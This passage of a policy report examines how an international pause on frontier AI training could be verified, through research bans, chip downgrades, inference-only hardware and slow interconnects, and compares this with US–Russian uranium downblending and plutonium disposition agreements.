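Governments could also ban certain AI research, whether people or agents do it. Scher's 28 measures include rewards for whistleblowers, search warrants, resident auditors and advance registration of research plans. He considers whistleblowers and intelligence gathering the most promising ways to find secret projects, and automated review of code and inference the best way to watch declared companies. He guesses that a ban would cut research effort in the banned areas to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level, but calls that figure speculative.

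All this research eventually needs training runs, and under one of his measures, inspectors would review the code of runs on monitored clusters and reject any that used new methods. A secret team might still invent a better algorithm on a few chips, but it couldn't use it to train a model in the country's largest data centres. The review wouldn't affect a run in a hidden data centre.

Secret AI projects have so far needed rare experts as well as chips, so most of the measures against them depend on people who might reveal them. If AI systems become good enough to do the research alone, a secret project will need only chips and a copy of a capable model. Scher therefore also suggests preventing such models from being built, for example by limiting computer code to 5 percent of a model's training data and setting a maximum score on tests of AI research. These rules would have to be in place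 before such models are built, because nobody has found a way to verify that a developer has deleted every copy of a model.

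## Downgrading existing chips and replacing them with inference-only chips

Inspectors would have less to watch if a country's chips could run AI models for users but were bad at training them. Governments could alter their existing chips, for example by locking the firmware (the built-in software that controls a chip). They could instead slow the connections between chips, or replace the chips with new ones that can only run models. The closest nuclear parallel is downblending, which turns weapons-grade uranium into reactor fuel.

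### Altering the chips

Any alteration has to exploit the fairly small differences between training and inference, one of which is memory. Training takes about 16 bytes per weight, because the chips store the weight, its latest correction and running averages of earlier corrections, while inference can use just one. A model with 70 billion weights therefore fits on one 80-gigabyte H100 for inference but needs at least 14 for training. Cutting each chip's memory would make training more awkward, but an owner with many chips could spread the model over more of them.

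Training also needs more precise numbers than inference, because it adds up tiny corrections that coarse rounding would erase. But a lock that allows only 4-bit arithmetic may no longer be enough to prevent training. In 2025, Nvidia researchers trained a 12-billion-weight model mostly in 4-bit numbers, keeping higher precision for the most sensitive steps.

Calculation speed is a better target. When a model writes text, the chip spends most of its time fetching weights from memory, so slower arithmetic delays the output only slightly. In training, the chip uses each weight for thousands of tokens at once, so arithmetic takes most of the time.

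A manufacturer can permanently switch off circuits by blowing tiny fuses inside the chip. Nvidia already disables 12 of the 144 processing units in every H100. It is unclear whether Nvidia could do the same to chips already in customers' racks. If it could, owners would have to replace the chips to regain the lost speed.

A firmware lock is quicker to install on existing chips, but an owner who gets hold of unlocked firmware can remove it just as quickly. In 2021, Nvidia similarly made some gaming cards detect cryptocurrency mining and run it at half speed. Within weeks, it accidentally published a driver that removed the limit from one model, and by May 2022 a mining company had software that restored full speed. A government would have far more resources than the miners had. Petrie's *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes thousands of small locks spread through a chip's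 circuits, which would be harder to bypass but would require new chips. Ansari counts enforcement built into hardware among the least mature mechanisms in his survey.

To check that chips had been altered, inspectors could pick some at random and time them on a standard calculation. But a slow result would show only that the lock was on during the test. To avoid a dispute like the one over the American submarine tubes, inspectors would also need to examine the firmware and let experts try to break the lock on a few sample chips.

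### Nvidia's chips for China

US export rules have already led Nvidia to downgrade its chips in two ways. In October 2022, the United States restricted sales to China of chips that combined very fast calculation with links of at least 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which had slower links but kept the full calculation speed of the A100 and H100. A year later, the United States based the limit on calculation speed instead, which stopped sales of both the A800 and H800. Nvidia then designed the H20, which had much slower calculation but full-speed links.

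| Chip | 16-bit speed (trillion FLOP per second) | Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | Links inside a server (gigabytes per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100, unrestricted version | 312 | 2.0 | 600 |
| A800 | 312 | 2.0 | 400 |
| H100, unrestricted version | 989 | 3.35 | 900 |
| H800 | 989 | 3.35 | 400 |
| H20 | 148 | 4.0 | 900 |

The slower links barely held back Chinese developers. In 2023, Baichuan reported training models on 1,024 A800s at more than 180 trillion FLOP per second per chip, or 58 percent of the maximum. DeepSeek pretrained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s in about 54 days. Based on the size of the model and its training data, the chips ran at roughly 35 percent of their maximum 16-bit speed, close to the 40 percent assumed in the example run of 5×10²⁶ FLOP. DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic in faster 8-bit numbers, so the chips could in theory have done more. It later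 used 512 H800s for the reinforcement learning that produced its R1 reasoning model.

DeepSeek's engineers worked around the slow links by reserving 20 of each chip's 132 processing units for handling traffic and arranging the model so that each token went to at most four servers. The export rule had also slowed the wrong links. It slowed the links in the table, which connect the eight chips inside a server, but did not restrict the separate network cards that carry traffic between servers.

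The H20 is a more serious downgrade, with about 15 percent of an H100's calculation speed. A million H20s would need about 98 days for the example run instead of 14.5. But the H20 reads its memory 19 percent faster, so it is slightly better at writing text for a small number of users. A chip can read each weight once and use it for every conversation it is handling. On paper, the H20 is faster than the H100 until about 44 conversations share each reading. Beyond that, it is slower because of its limited calculation speed.

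Somala considers the H20 a significant gap in the export controls, because it leaves China with good hardware for inference. The same specifications would be roughly the goal of an agreement meant to keep inference and stop training. But they would slow reinforcement learning much less than pretraining, because so much of reinforcement learning consists of generating answers. The reinforcement-learning run calculated earlier, which took about 19,900 hours of H100 time, would take about 3.3 times as long on H20s. If the developer used only a quarter of the answers to update the model, it would take only 1.8 times as long.

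### Fast links only within a small group

An AI agreement could reverse the approach of the 2022 export rule by keeping links fast within small groups of chips and slowing the links between groups. In 2024, Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, described such a scheme, calling each group a "fixed set". Each chip would check the cryptographic identity of its partners before opening a fast link to them, and could exchange data with chips outside the set only slowly.

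Training would suffer because every chip has to share its results with all the others before the next step can begin, as Stratechery's *The Inference Shift* explains. If a model has 100 billion weights and each correction takes two bytes, each group of chips has to send 200 gigabytes of corrections per step, or 20 gigabytes per second if a step takes ten seconds. A group that answers questions sends only text. At 10,000 tokens per second and about four bytes per token, it needs 40 kilobytes per second, which is 500,000 times less.

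Inspectors could roughly enforce an inference-only restriction on today's hardware by removing the fast network cards and cables between servers. They could check whether the owner had reinstalled this equipment and use meters on the remaining cables to measure how much data was passing. The owner might need a few weeks to replace the cards, mostly to buy and install them. Identity checks inside the chips would be harder to undo, but they would need secure firmware or new chips.

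The size of each fixed set matters a lot, because manufacturers keep building larger ones. AI Central's *Tools For The Job* describes AMD's Helios rack, which has 72 accelerators and 31 terabytes of memory. If each accelerator were five times as fast as an H100, one rack could pass the 10²⁴ FLOP limit in MIRI's draft in about 80 days without any outside connection. Fixed sets could therefore hinder very large runs, but inspectors would still need another way to enforce a limit as low as MIRI's.

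### Training with little communication

Developers can also use training methods that pass much less data between groups. In 2023, Google DeepMind published a method called DiLoCo, in which each group trains its own copy of the model for many steps. The groups then share the changes in their weights, average them and continue from the result. In small experiments with eight groups, sharing once every 500 steps produced models about as good as those from ordinary training. Google researchers later tested the method on models with up to 10 billion weights.

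In the example above, a group that shares every 500 steps has 5,000 seconds to send its 200 gigabytes. That takes 40 megabytes per second, which a good office internet connection can manage. Ansari notes that a 2023 US executive order, since revoked, had a reporting rule for clusters that covered only those with networks faster than 100 gigabits per second. That threshold is more than 300 times the speed the group needs.

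A fixed set could have a much lower limit, such as one megabyte per second, which is still 25 times what the group needs for text. Sending 200 gigabytes at that rate would take 2.3 days, while the 500 training steps take less than an hour and a half, so the chips would be training only about 2 percent of the time. But some recent methods compress the shared changes about a hundredfold, which would raise that to about 70 percent. The limit would also inconvenience honest owners who handle video or want to load new models, though it would make stealing a model much slower.

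Published training runs are still small by the standards of leading companies. Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights, across three continents in late 2024, using about 6×10²² FLOP. In May 2025, it released INTELLECT-2, using computers around the world to generate the answers for reinforcement learning. That month, Nous Research began pretraining Consilience, a model with 40 billion weights, over the internet. Nous planned to use about 20 trillion tokens, which would take 4.8×10²⁴ FLOP. Covenant-72B, finished in early 2026, is among the largest completed runs of this kind. Training its 72 billion weights on about 1.1 trillion tokens took roughly 4.8×10²³ FLOP, which is about half of MIRI's limit and a thousandth of the example run.

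It is unclear how many groups low-communication training can support. As more groups train separately, their copies of the model drift apart, and each adds less to the average. Covenant-72B had around 20 groups training at a time. A million chips in groups of 72 would form nearly 14,000 groups, and nobody has shown that the method works well with close to that many. A developer might arrange the groups in a hierarchy, so that they share often with their neighbours and rarely with everyone else, but slow links would hinder that too.

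The earlier estimate of about five months for a cluster with permanently slow links was based on utilisation falling from 40 to 4 percent. If low-communication methods kept utilisation at 20 percent, the run would take 29 days. Governments should therefore rely on slow links only as an extra obstacle.

A developer could also make a training run harder to notice by dividing it among several cloud providers, which, according to Ansari, makes software that detects training less accurate. MIRI's draft would still treat the scattered chips as one cluster. *The Closing Window* would also restrict research that advances distributed training. That might slow further improvements, but DiLoCo and many of its successors are already public.

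### Chips built only for inference

A new chip can leave out the hardware that training needs. The closest existing example is the HC1, which the Toronto start-up Taalas brought to market in early 2026. AI Central's *Hardwired* explains that the chip's circuits permanently contain the weights of one model, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. An ordinary accelerator loads weights from memory, but in the HC1 a single transistor can store four bits of a weight and multiply by them, so nobody can overwrite the weights with better ones.

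According to Taalas, the HC1 generates about 17,000 tokens per second for one user, 74 times as many as Nvidia's H200, and draws about 200 watts. Nobody had published independent tests when AI Central described the chip. Most of the model's weights are rounded to 3-bit numbers, which makes its answers somewhat worse than those the same model gives on ordinary accelerators.

The model is also very small by current standards. At the same density, a model with a trillion weights would need 125 such chips working together, and Taalas has not yet shown that it can build such a system efficiently. Taalas's next version, planned for late 2026 or early 2027, uses a more standard 4-bit format.

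Inspectors could verify a chip of this kind at the factory. They could compare the design with the masks (the stencils that print circuits onto silicon), then take a few finished chips apart under a microscope. According to AI Central, only two of the HC1's roughly 100 metal layers depend on the model, so inspectors would need to check only those two for each newly approved model. Once the chips had left the factory, inspectors would have much less reason to watch them than to watch H100s.

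Most hardware that companies sell for inference is far more flexible. *Exstill* (2026) describes a chip that fixes a model's architecture, the sequence of calculations the model performs, but loads the weights from outside. Its designers consider this an advantage because customers can install a newly trained model without buying new chips. Under an agreement, however, the chip could run a banned model with the same architecture. Cerebras sells very fast inference on wafer-sized chips that can also train models.

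The current trend in inference hardware also complicates replacement. AI Central describes several partnerships in 2025 and 2026 that split inference between two types of chip, one to process the user's prompt and another to generate the answer. Processing a prompt means handling many tokens at once, which takes the same fast arithmetic as training, so companies generally use GPUs or similar accelerators for it. An agreement that allowed everything sold as inference hardware would therefore leave a lot of training capacity in place, which makes the answer-generating chips better candidates for inference-only replacements.

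### Whether an inference-only chip could train after all

A chip without the circuits or memory for the backward pass used in training could still train a model by trial and error. The owner would make a small random change to all the weights and run the model, then make the opposite change to the original weights and run it again. If the first version did better, the owner would move the weights in that direction.

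In 2023, Sadhika Malladi and colleagues used this approach to adapt existing models with up to 66 billion weights. On most of their tasks, it performed nearly as well as ordinary training and needed only as much memory as inference. But each pair of runs shows only which of two versions is better, whereas one backward pass shows how to adjust every weight. The method can therefore work for adapting a trained model to a task, but it seems far too inefficient for training a frontier model from scratch.

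An owner could do this with any chip that accepts new weights, including one like Exstill. Even the HC1 is partly adjustable, because it has a small memory for adapters, which are extra weights that adjust a model's behaviour without changing the original ones. In 2025, the company Thinking Machines Lab reported that, for reinforcement learning, training only adapters worked about as well as training the whole model.

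A more practical way for a developer to misuse the chip would be to have HC1s generate answers, use a few ordinary accelerators to train an adapter on the best ones, load the adapter into the HC1s and repeat. The reinforcement-learning run calculated earlier needed 64 billion tokens. If Taalas's speed claim is right, 44 HC1s could generate that many in a day, though with a smaller model than the one in the calculation. To prevent this, the chip would have to either leave out support for adapters or reject any without an approved digital signature. Leaving it out is safer, because someone might break the signature check.

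The factories would also need monitoring. Taalas says it can ship cards about two months after it receives a new model's weights, so a country that had secretly trained a forbidden model could soon mass-produce chips that run it. The machines that print inference-only chips can also print training-capable ones. Even with the masks ready, a country with no old chips left would first have to wait about three months for the wafers. Training as the new chips arrived would take a calculated 17 to 141 days more, for a total of 3.5 to 7.6 months.

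The HC1 needs neither high-bandwidth memory nor advanced packaging, the two bottlenecks in AI chip production in 2025. If no inference-only chips needed them, governments could close those production lines without giving up inference. A country breaking the agreement would then have to reopen the lines first, which might well delay it.

### The hardwired pause

In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers proposed using inference-only chips to stop the training of frontier models for about ten years. Companies would stop making training-capable chips and make inference-only ones instead. Two of the researchers, the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, explained the plan in an interview with Nautilus. The plan assumes that the United States and China both want to pause if each can check that the other is pausing. Holliday said the new chips could also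 block any model that had not passed safety standards.

The plan tries to get around the main commercial weakness of chips like the HC1, which is that they become obsolete when a better model comes out, as now happens every few months. Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday argue in *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA* that chips for a single model would become more attractive to make if nobody trained new frontier models. The plan would also weaken an effect in Gan's model, where computing power that keeps growing during a pause makes cheating ever easier. The growth would be in chips that can't train models, though they could still help with research.

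Existing chips are harder to deal with because companies would need time to design and make replacements. At the 2026 production rate estimated earlier, replacing 20 million H100-equivalents would take nearly seven months once the new production lines were running at full speed. Fithian told Nautilus that in the meantime, governments would register the old chips and verify that they weren't being used for training. He acknowledged that researchers are still developing the tools for this.

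Once enough inference-only chips were available, the old ones "would be phased out" so that they couldn't fuel a renewed race, according to the English version of the article in Mint. The article doesn't specify whether owners would destroy the chips or store them. By the earlier estimates, a country with chips in a sealed warehouse could finish the example run in 1.5 to 4.5 months, sooner than if it had to make new ones, so destroying the old chips would fit the stated purpose better. Some would probably survive even then, because the article also suggests internationally governed "scientific preserves" where researchers could use training-capable chips for declared, open work.

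The plan also depends on finding nearly all the old chips. Krueger (2026), in *The midterms weren't really about data centers*, writes that the researchers' analysis suggests governments could locate and govern more than 99.9 percent of them. Fithian's reason is that chips are expensive equipment and leave records when companies make them, sell them and deduct their cost from taxes. This is convincing for most American data centres, but much less so for smuggled chips, whose buyers have tried to avoid such records. Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents in China would be 3.3 percent of a world stock of 20 million, so governments would have to find nearly all of those too.

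If they succeeded and only 0.1 percent of the chips stayed hidden, those 20,000 chips would need about two years for the example run. Fithian thinks cheating on the necessary scale would be very difficult. He estimates that training GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's leading model, probably took more than 100,000 chips and four to six months.

Better algorithms could make much smaller clusters dangerous within the ten years. Mint's article acknowledges that the length of the pause depends on how quickly training becomes more efficient. If the computation needed fell by a factor of three each year, it would be about 59,000 times lower after a decade, and sixteen H100s could train a model as capable as the one in the example in about 15 days. If it only halved each year, the same sixteen chips would need about 2.4 years. For the pause to last ten years, governments would therefore probably have to slow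 research on algorithms as well as replace the chips.

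## Weapons uranium turned into reactor fuel

A government that replaced its training chips with inference-only ones would give up a dangerous capability and keep a useful one. Russia did something similar between 1995 and 2013, when it diluted 500 tonnes of weapons uranium into reactor fuel, which American power plants bought. This is the most encouraging precedent for converting surplus chips instead of destroying them, although uranium is much easier to convert.

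### How enrichment works

Natural uranium contains 0.7 percent U-235, the isotope that can sustain a chain reaction. Nearly all the rest is U-238. Most reactors need 3 to 5 percent U-235, and bomb designers prefer more than 90 percent. The two isotopes behave the same chemically, so an enrichment plant has to separate them by weight. It turns the uranium into a gas and spins it in centrifuges, which push the slightly heavier U-238 towards the wall. Each centrifuge separates the isotopes only slightly, so the gas passes through a long chain of them. Engineers measure enrichment work in separative work units (SWU), and a modern Western centrifuge delivers about 50 a year.

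Most of the effort in enriching uranium comes early, when there is the most U-238 to remove. The physicist Holdren (2026), in *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs*, calculates that producing a kilogram of uranium enriched to 93 percent takes 232 kilograms of natural uranium. By the time the plant has reached 5 percent, it has only about 20 kilograms left to process.

### How Russia diluted the uranium

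Downblending runs the other way and is much easier. Russian workers cut warhead parts into metal shavings, burned the shavings to an oxide and turned the oxide into gas. They then mixed this gas with a much weaker one, the blendstock, which contained 1.5 percent U-235. For one kilogram of weapons uranium at 90 percent and 29.5 kilograms of blendstock, the sum is:

(1 × 90% + 29.5 × 1.5%) ÷ 30.5 ≈ 4.4%

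Each kilogram of weapons uranium yields 30.5 kilograms of ordinary reactor fuel material. At that ratio, 500 tonnes should yield about 15,250 tonnes. World Nuclear News' *Russia completes Megatons to Megawatts work* reports an actual total of 15,259 tonnes.

Pavlov and Rybachenkov (2013), in *The U.S.-Russian Uranium Deal*, explain that Russia enriched depleted uranium, the waste from enrichment, to 1.5 percent and used it to dilute its weapons uranium. Natural uranium would have been a cheaper blendstock, but weapons uranium contains a lot of U-234, a third isotope that makes fuel work less well, and the mixture had to meet an industry limit on U-234. Russia therefore had to keep enriching uranium, and it welcomed the work for its plants.

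### The terms and the results

Thomas Neff, an MIT researcher, proposed the idea in 1991, as the Soviet Union was collapsing. American officials feared that someone might steal or sell its nuclear material, and Russia needed money. In February 1993, the two governments signed an agreement that became known as Megatons to Megawatts. Russia would dilute 500 tonnes of weapons uranium in its own plants over 20 years. Tenex, a Russian state company, would sell the fuel material to USEC, an American company that the US government owned until 1998 and that already supplied power plants.

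The first shipment arrived in June 1995, and the US energy secretary announced the last in November 2013. The governments had expected Russia to earn about $12 billion. Pavlov and Rybachenkov estimate that it earned up to $17 billion, of which about $13 billion went to the treasury. That is up to $34,000 for each kilogram of weapons uranium. By contrast, Russia spent about $125,000 a tonne on destroying chemical weapons and earned nothing from it.

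The US Department of Energy said the fuel had generated nearly 10 percent of American electricity for 15 years, or about half of the country's nuclear power, according to Oak Ridge Today's *Final milestone in U.S.-Russian partnership converting nuclear warheads into fuel* (2013). The U.S. Energy Information Administration's *Megatons to Megawatts program will conclude at the end of 2013* (2013) gives a lower share, about a third of the enrichment that American reactors needed over the whole programme. Nuclear plants supply about a fifth of the country's electricity, so a third of that would be closer to 7 percent. The second figure is probably lower partly because it includes the early years, when deliveries were small.

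### How hard it would be to undo

Anyone with an enrichment plant can turn reactor fuel back into weapons uranium. The next table shows how long a plant of 2,900 modern centrifuges, which can keep one large reactor supplied, would take to make 25 kilograms, enough for one warhead. The times are calculated from Holdren's figures for the enrichment work.

| Starting material | Work per kilogram of 93 percent uranium | Time for 25 kilograms |
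|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium, 0.7 percent | 202 SWU | 13 days |
| Reactor fuel, 5 percent | 58 SWU | 3.6 days |
| Uranium at 60 percent, such as Iran's | 5.3 SWU | 8 hours |

Enriching uranium to 5 percent for reactor fuel therefore takes 71 percent of the work needed to reach weapons grade. The times do not include rearranging the pipes between centrifuges or turning finished fuel back into gas. NPEC (2004), an American non-proliferation group, described how a country could convert the fuel by seizing fresh rods and crushing the pellets inside. It estimated that a fifth of the total work would remain, somewhat less than Holdren's 29 percent. The share depends partly on how much U-235 the plant leaves in its waste.

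Russia has the largest enrichment industry in the world, with a capacity of 27.1 million SWU a year, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Uranium Enrichment*. If Russia had kept all the diluted uranium, plants with that capacity could have re-enriched it to recover 500 tonnes of weapons uranium in roughly 13 months. But the fuel was in America, and starting from natural uranium, the same plants would need about 3.7 years and the uranium from 116,000 tonnes of ore concentrate. Other governments would have a good chance of noticing an effort that large.

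The conversion therefore made returning the uranium to weapons use slower and easier to detect. NNSA (2008), the US nuclear weapons agency, described it as a commitment to "irreversibly eliminate" the uranium, which was an overstatement while the fuel was unused. A reactor completes the elimination by splitting most of the U-235, leaving uranium that is only about 1 percent U-235. The used fuel also contains some plutonium, which can't be made harmless by the same kind of dilution.

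Thomas (2013), in *Update on HEU Downblending in Russia*, expected USEC to keep delivering the Russian material to fuel manufacturers into 2015. Russian monitors had the right to visit American plants to check that the material was used for fuel, not weapons.

### What the American monitors could see

American monitors worked at four plants in closed Russian cities. Under the rules of the late 1990s, they could visit each plant up to six times a year for five days, with 30 working days' notice. They also had a permanent office at the plant in Novouralsk, where two to four of them could watch the blending every day. They put seals on containers, copied the plants' accounts and checked the uranium at several stages.

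U-235 emits gamma rays of a characteristic energy, and in a large enough sample of even composition, their rate is proportional to the enrichment. A detector and a laptop can therefore measure the uranium's enrichment without anyone opening its container. The Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *A Transparent Success* (2013) reports 2,500 to 3,000 such measurements a year. From 1999, the monitors also had instruments on the pipes at the blending point that continuously recorded the gas's enrichment and flow. The designers kept this equipment simple because it had to run for long periods with hardly any American access.

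The monitoring took years to set up. Russia delivered about a third of the fuel it supplied from 1995 to 1998 before the measures were in place at the plants involved. GAO reports that the US government allowed this because it wanted the weapons uranium diluted and out of Russia while negotiators settled the details. In late 1996, Russia accepted stronger checks in return for a $100 million advance on future deliveries. Even so, the first continuous monitor arrived two years late, partly because Russian officials worried about how the Americans would use its data.

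The Americans never entered the plants where Russia took its warheads apart. The shape of a weapon part is secret, so for years they couldn't watch workers cut the parts into shavings either, although they had suggested covering the parts. They could confirm that a sealed container held weapons-grade uranium, but gamma-ray readings couldn't show whether it came from a warhead or a storeroom. The figure of 20,000 warheads comes from dividing 500 tonnes of uranium by 25 kilograms per warhead, and nobody outside Russia checked it by counting the warheads.

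Wherever the uranium came from, Russia had 500 tonnes less of it to put into weapons. But the deal didn't prove that Russia had fewer warheads.

### Why it lasted twenty years

Each side risked little at a time because USEC paid for the enrichment, about two thirds of the fuel's value, within 60 days of each delivery. If USEC stopped paying, it would lose a large part of its supply, since Russian uranium made up over half of its sales by 2000. Russia would lose income by stopping deliveries, and in 1999 that income was almost 3 percent of the government's revenue, according to Pavlov and Rybachenkov. USEC already had customers, so nobody had to invent a use for the material. Enrichment is also easy to measure, so both sides could agree on what they were trading.

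The arrangement still nearly failed over the remaining third of the value, which was for the natural uranium a plant would have needed to make the same fuel in the usual way. In 1996, Congress passed a law to privatise USEC, under which USEC would stop paying for this share and instead give Russia an equal amount of natural uranium to sell. The same law limited how much of it Russia could sell in the United States. Europe had restrictions too, and the world price was falling, so Russia was diluting bomb material and getting paid for only part of it.

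Russia stopped deliveries for much of 1997 and again from late 1998. Pavlov and Rybachenkov write that the programme was "on the brink of complete collapse". Congress rescued it by providing $325 million to buy the unsold uranium from 1997 and 1998, and in March 1999 three Western companies took an option to buy more. Nationalists in the Russian parliament still wanted to withdraw from the programme, arguing that Russia was selling its uranium far too cheaply, but parliament rejected withdrawal.

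USEC, by then a private company, threatened to leave the deal. It had agreed to a fixed price just before the market price of enrichment fell, and in 1999 it asked the US government for $200 million to make up for lost profit. The energy secretary doubted that it needed any money, and USEC stayed without getting any, according to GAO. In 2000, Russia halted shipments because a Swiss company with a claim against the Russian government might seize the payments. President Clinton declared a national emergency to protect the payments. In 2002, the US and Russian governments approved a price for enrichment tied to the market, according to the Office of Nuclear Fuel Supply Security's *HEU Agreement*.

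These disputes were about money, and the governments could settle them with money. None was about whether Russia was secretly keeping the uranium it had promised to dilute. A dispute over cheating would be harder to settle that way.

Russia declined to extend the deal after 2013. According to The Moscow Times (2013), a spokesman for Russia's nuclear corporation asked, "Why should we do even more?" and noted that only Russia had diluted so much. The United States had diluted more than 140 tonnes of its own weapons uranium. Russia continued to sell ordinary reactor fuel to American power plants after the deal ended.

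### Which chip option comes closest

Monitored use resembles turning weapons uranium into reactor fuel, since the owner puts a dangerous asset to peaceful work and earns money from it, but it is easier to reverse. Downblending changes the uranium, and a reactor then uses it up. Chips running inference do wear out, but those that still work can train as well as before. Their owner needs only different software to go back to training, whereas a country with reactor fuel needs thousands of centrifuges to make weapons uranium again.

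Inference-only replacement chips are more like reactor fuel, in that they are useful but poorly suited to the forbidden purpose. However, nobody can make them out of the old chips, which remain just as dangerous until someone destroys them. This option therefore requires both destroying the old chips and buying new ones.

Permanently downgrading chips is the closest match to blending down uranium, if manufacturers can blow the fuses inside chips that customers already own. Both methods physically change the material or chip and leave it useful for peaceful work. A firmware lock is a poor match because it leaves the chip's circuits unchanged.

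Even a permanent downgrade would achieve less than downblending did. Uranium enriched to 5 percent can't produce a nuclear explosion, no matter how much a country accumulates, but enough slow chips can do the same work as fast ones. Seven million H100s cut to the calculation speed of Nvidia's H20 could complete the example run in about two weeks, the same time as a million H100s at full speed.

The deal's commercial terms would also be hard to copy. USEC paid Russia for uranium it could resell, but a government that paid its rival to shred a million H100s would spend about $31 billion and receive only scrap. If the chips were permanently slowed instead, it might only need to pay for the lost speed. Either way, the parties would need a pricing rule from the start, since chips lose value much faster than uranium. Trading in small batches would be easier to copy. If both countries destroyed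 or altered matching batches every week, neither would be more than one batch ahead of the other.

Russia could also give up 500 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and still have far more than its remaining weapons required. By Western estimates, it had about 1,200 tonnes in the 1990s, so diluting 500 left some 700. Giving up the same share of a million chips would leave about 580,000, enough to finish the example run in 25 days instead of 14.5.

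## The plutonium agreement and the dispute over what counts as disposal

The United States and Russia also agreed to get rid of surplus weapons plutonium, but this time they failed. Under the Plutonium Management and Disposition Agreement of 2000, each country was to dispose of at least 34 tonnes, together enough for about 17,000 weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia, U.S. Sign Plutonium Disposition Pact*. The United States planned to turn its share into reactor fuel, found this too expensive, and decided to dilute and bury the plutonium instead. Russia objected that this wasn't disposal. It suspended the agreement in 2016 and withdrew in 2025, before either country had disposed of any plutonium under its terms.

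### Why dilution works for uranium but not for plutonium

Diluting weapons uranium with U-238 makes it useless for bombs until an enrichment plant separates the two again. There is no comparable way to dilute plutonium. The National Academy of Sciences' *Management and Disposition of Excess Weapons Plutonium* explains that almost any combination of plutonium isotopes can be used to make a nuclear weapon, though some are less convenient.

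Pu-239, the plutonium isotope most useful for weapons, forms in a reactor when U-238 absorbs a neutron. If the fuel stays in the reactor, some of the Pu-239 absorbs another neutron and becomes Pu-240. Pu-240 gives off neutrons by itself, which can start a weapon's chain reaction too early and make the explosion smaller. The agreement counts plutonium as weapons-grade if it has no more than one part Pu-240 to ten parts Pu-239.

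Plutonium from ordinary power reactors has far more Pu-240 than that, but it can still be used in weapons. Lyman and von Hippel (2016), in *Dealing with Russia's Concerns about the Isotopics of Disposed Plutonium*, quote a 1997 US Department of Energy assessment. It concluded that even a first-generation bomb design would reliably yield one or a few kilotons with such plutonium, and that the United States or Russia could use it to make weapons about as good as their existing ones.

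Mixing plutonium with a different element doesn't make it permanently harmless either, because a chemical plant can separate the two again. Using it as reactor fuel does more, because the reactor splits some of the plutonium, raises the share of Pu-240 in the rest, and leaves it mixed with intensely radioactive waste. Recovering the remaining plutonium then requires a heavily shielded plant with remote-controlled equipment.

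The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, therefore proposed a "spent-fuel standard". Disposal would be good enough if it made the weapons plutonium about as hard to recover and use as the plutonium in ordinary used reactor fuel.

A method can meet that standard and still leave most of the plutonium in existence. The agreement required fuel in American reactors to produce at least 20,000 megawatt-days of heat per tonne. Splitting one gram of plutonium or uranium releases about one megawatt-day, so reaching the minimum means splitting about 20 kilograms of the two metals per tonne of fuel. If each tonne started with 50 kilograms of plutonium, at least 30 would then remain, plus any new plutonium formed from the uranium.

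### What the two governments agreed

The original agreement allowed disposal by irradiation in a reactor or by immobilisation with highly radioactive waste, according to a White House announcement published by International Information Programs (2000). The United States planned to use both methods. According to The Moscow Times' *How Russia Tried to Con the US Out of Money for Plutonium* (2025), Russia insisted on using plutonium as fuel, which worried the Americans because Russia's fast reactor could make new plutonium as well as burn the old.

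Russia's first plan, to use ordinary water-cooled reactors, stalled. In 2010, the two governments amended the agreement so that Russia could use its BN-600 and BN-800 fast reactors, which do not slow neutrons down. Russia would have to remove a ring of the BN-600 in which new plutonium could form, and run the BN-800 so that it made less plutonium than it consumed. The United States would make mixed-oxide (MOX) fuel, a blend of plutonium and uranium oxides, for its water-cooled reactors. Each country aimed to start in 2018 and dispose of at least 1.3 tonnes of plutonium a year. At that rate, 34 tonnes would take about 26 years.

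The amended text, in the State Department's *2000 Plutonium Management and Disposition Agreement as amended by the 2010 Protocol* (2010), contains a test that inspectors could apply with instruments. Each used fuel assembly from an American reactor had to:

- carry a unique identifier
- have produced the minimum amount of heat
- still give off at least one sievert per hour at a distance of one metre, 30 years after leaving the reactor

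At that radiation level, a person standing a metre away would receive a potentially fatal dose in four or five hours. The Russian fuel had to meet similar criteria. The plutonium counted towards the 34 tonnes only once the other country had confirmed the result.

Inspections were to begin at the fuel factory, so inspectors couldn't have confirmed that the plutonium came from warheads. The uranium deal had the same gap. The agreement also let each country mix in up to 12 percent of other plutonium, partly to protect secrets about what its weapons contained.

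The rules for changing plans were less complete. A country could switch to different facilities if it gave 90 days' notice, presented a detailed plan and refunded any aid the other side had given for the old ones. Switching to a different method required the other side's written consent, but the agreement set no standard for new methods. A joint commission was to settle disputes, but it could decide only if both countries agreed.

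### The American fuel plant

When construction of the American MOX plant began in South Carolina in 2007, the Department of Energy expected it to cost just under $5 billion. By 2016, its estimate was about $17 billion. A 2002 federal law required the department to pay South Carolina penalties if the plant fell behind schedule. The department had wanted to end the project since 2014, according to the Arms Control Association's *Panel Vets U.S. Plutonium Disposal Plan*, but Congress, led by South Carolina's members, kept it going.

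The first Trump administration cancelled the plant in 2018. By then its expected cost had reached almost $48 billion, with completion in the 2040s, according to Investor.bg, a Bulgarian news site relaying a Bloomberg report. That figure presumably includes decades of operation as well as construction. In a release reprinted in nuclear-news' *Public Interest Groups Warn National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) on Plutonium Giveaway* (2026), two campaign groups and their lawyers put the amount already spent at about $7 billion and say the government is converting the unfinished plant into a factory for new warhead cores.

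At $48 billion, disposing of 34 tonnes of plutonium would have cost about $1.4 million a kilogram, while Russia earned up to $34,000 for each kilogram of weapons uranium it diluted. Turning plutonium into fuel is expensive partly because workers have to handle it inside sealed boxes and guard it like a weapon. The fuel then has to compete with ordinary uranium fuel.

The replacement plan, called dilute and dispose, was much cheaper. Workers would turn the plutonium into an oxide and blend it with an inert material, once known as "stardust", whose composition is classified, according to ExchangeMonitor (2020). They would then bury the mixture in the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, a repository in a salt bed about 650 metres under New Mexico. The National Academies' *DOE Plan to Dilute and Dispose of Surplus Plutonium at New Mexico* (2020) reported an estimated cost of $18.2 billion over more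 than 30 years, or about $535,000 a kilogram. The panel judged the plan technically viable, provided the department solved several implementation problems.

### Whether buried plutonium is gone

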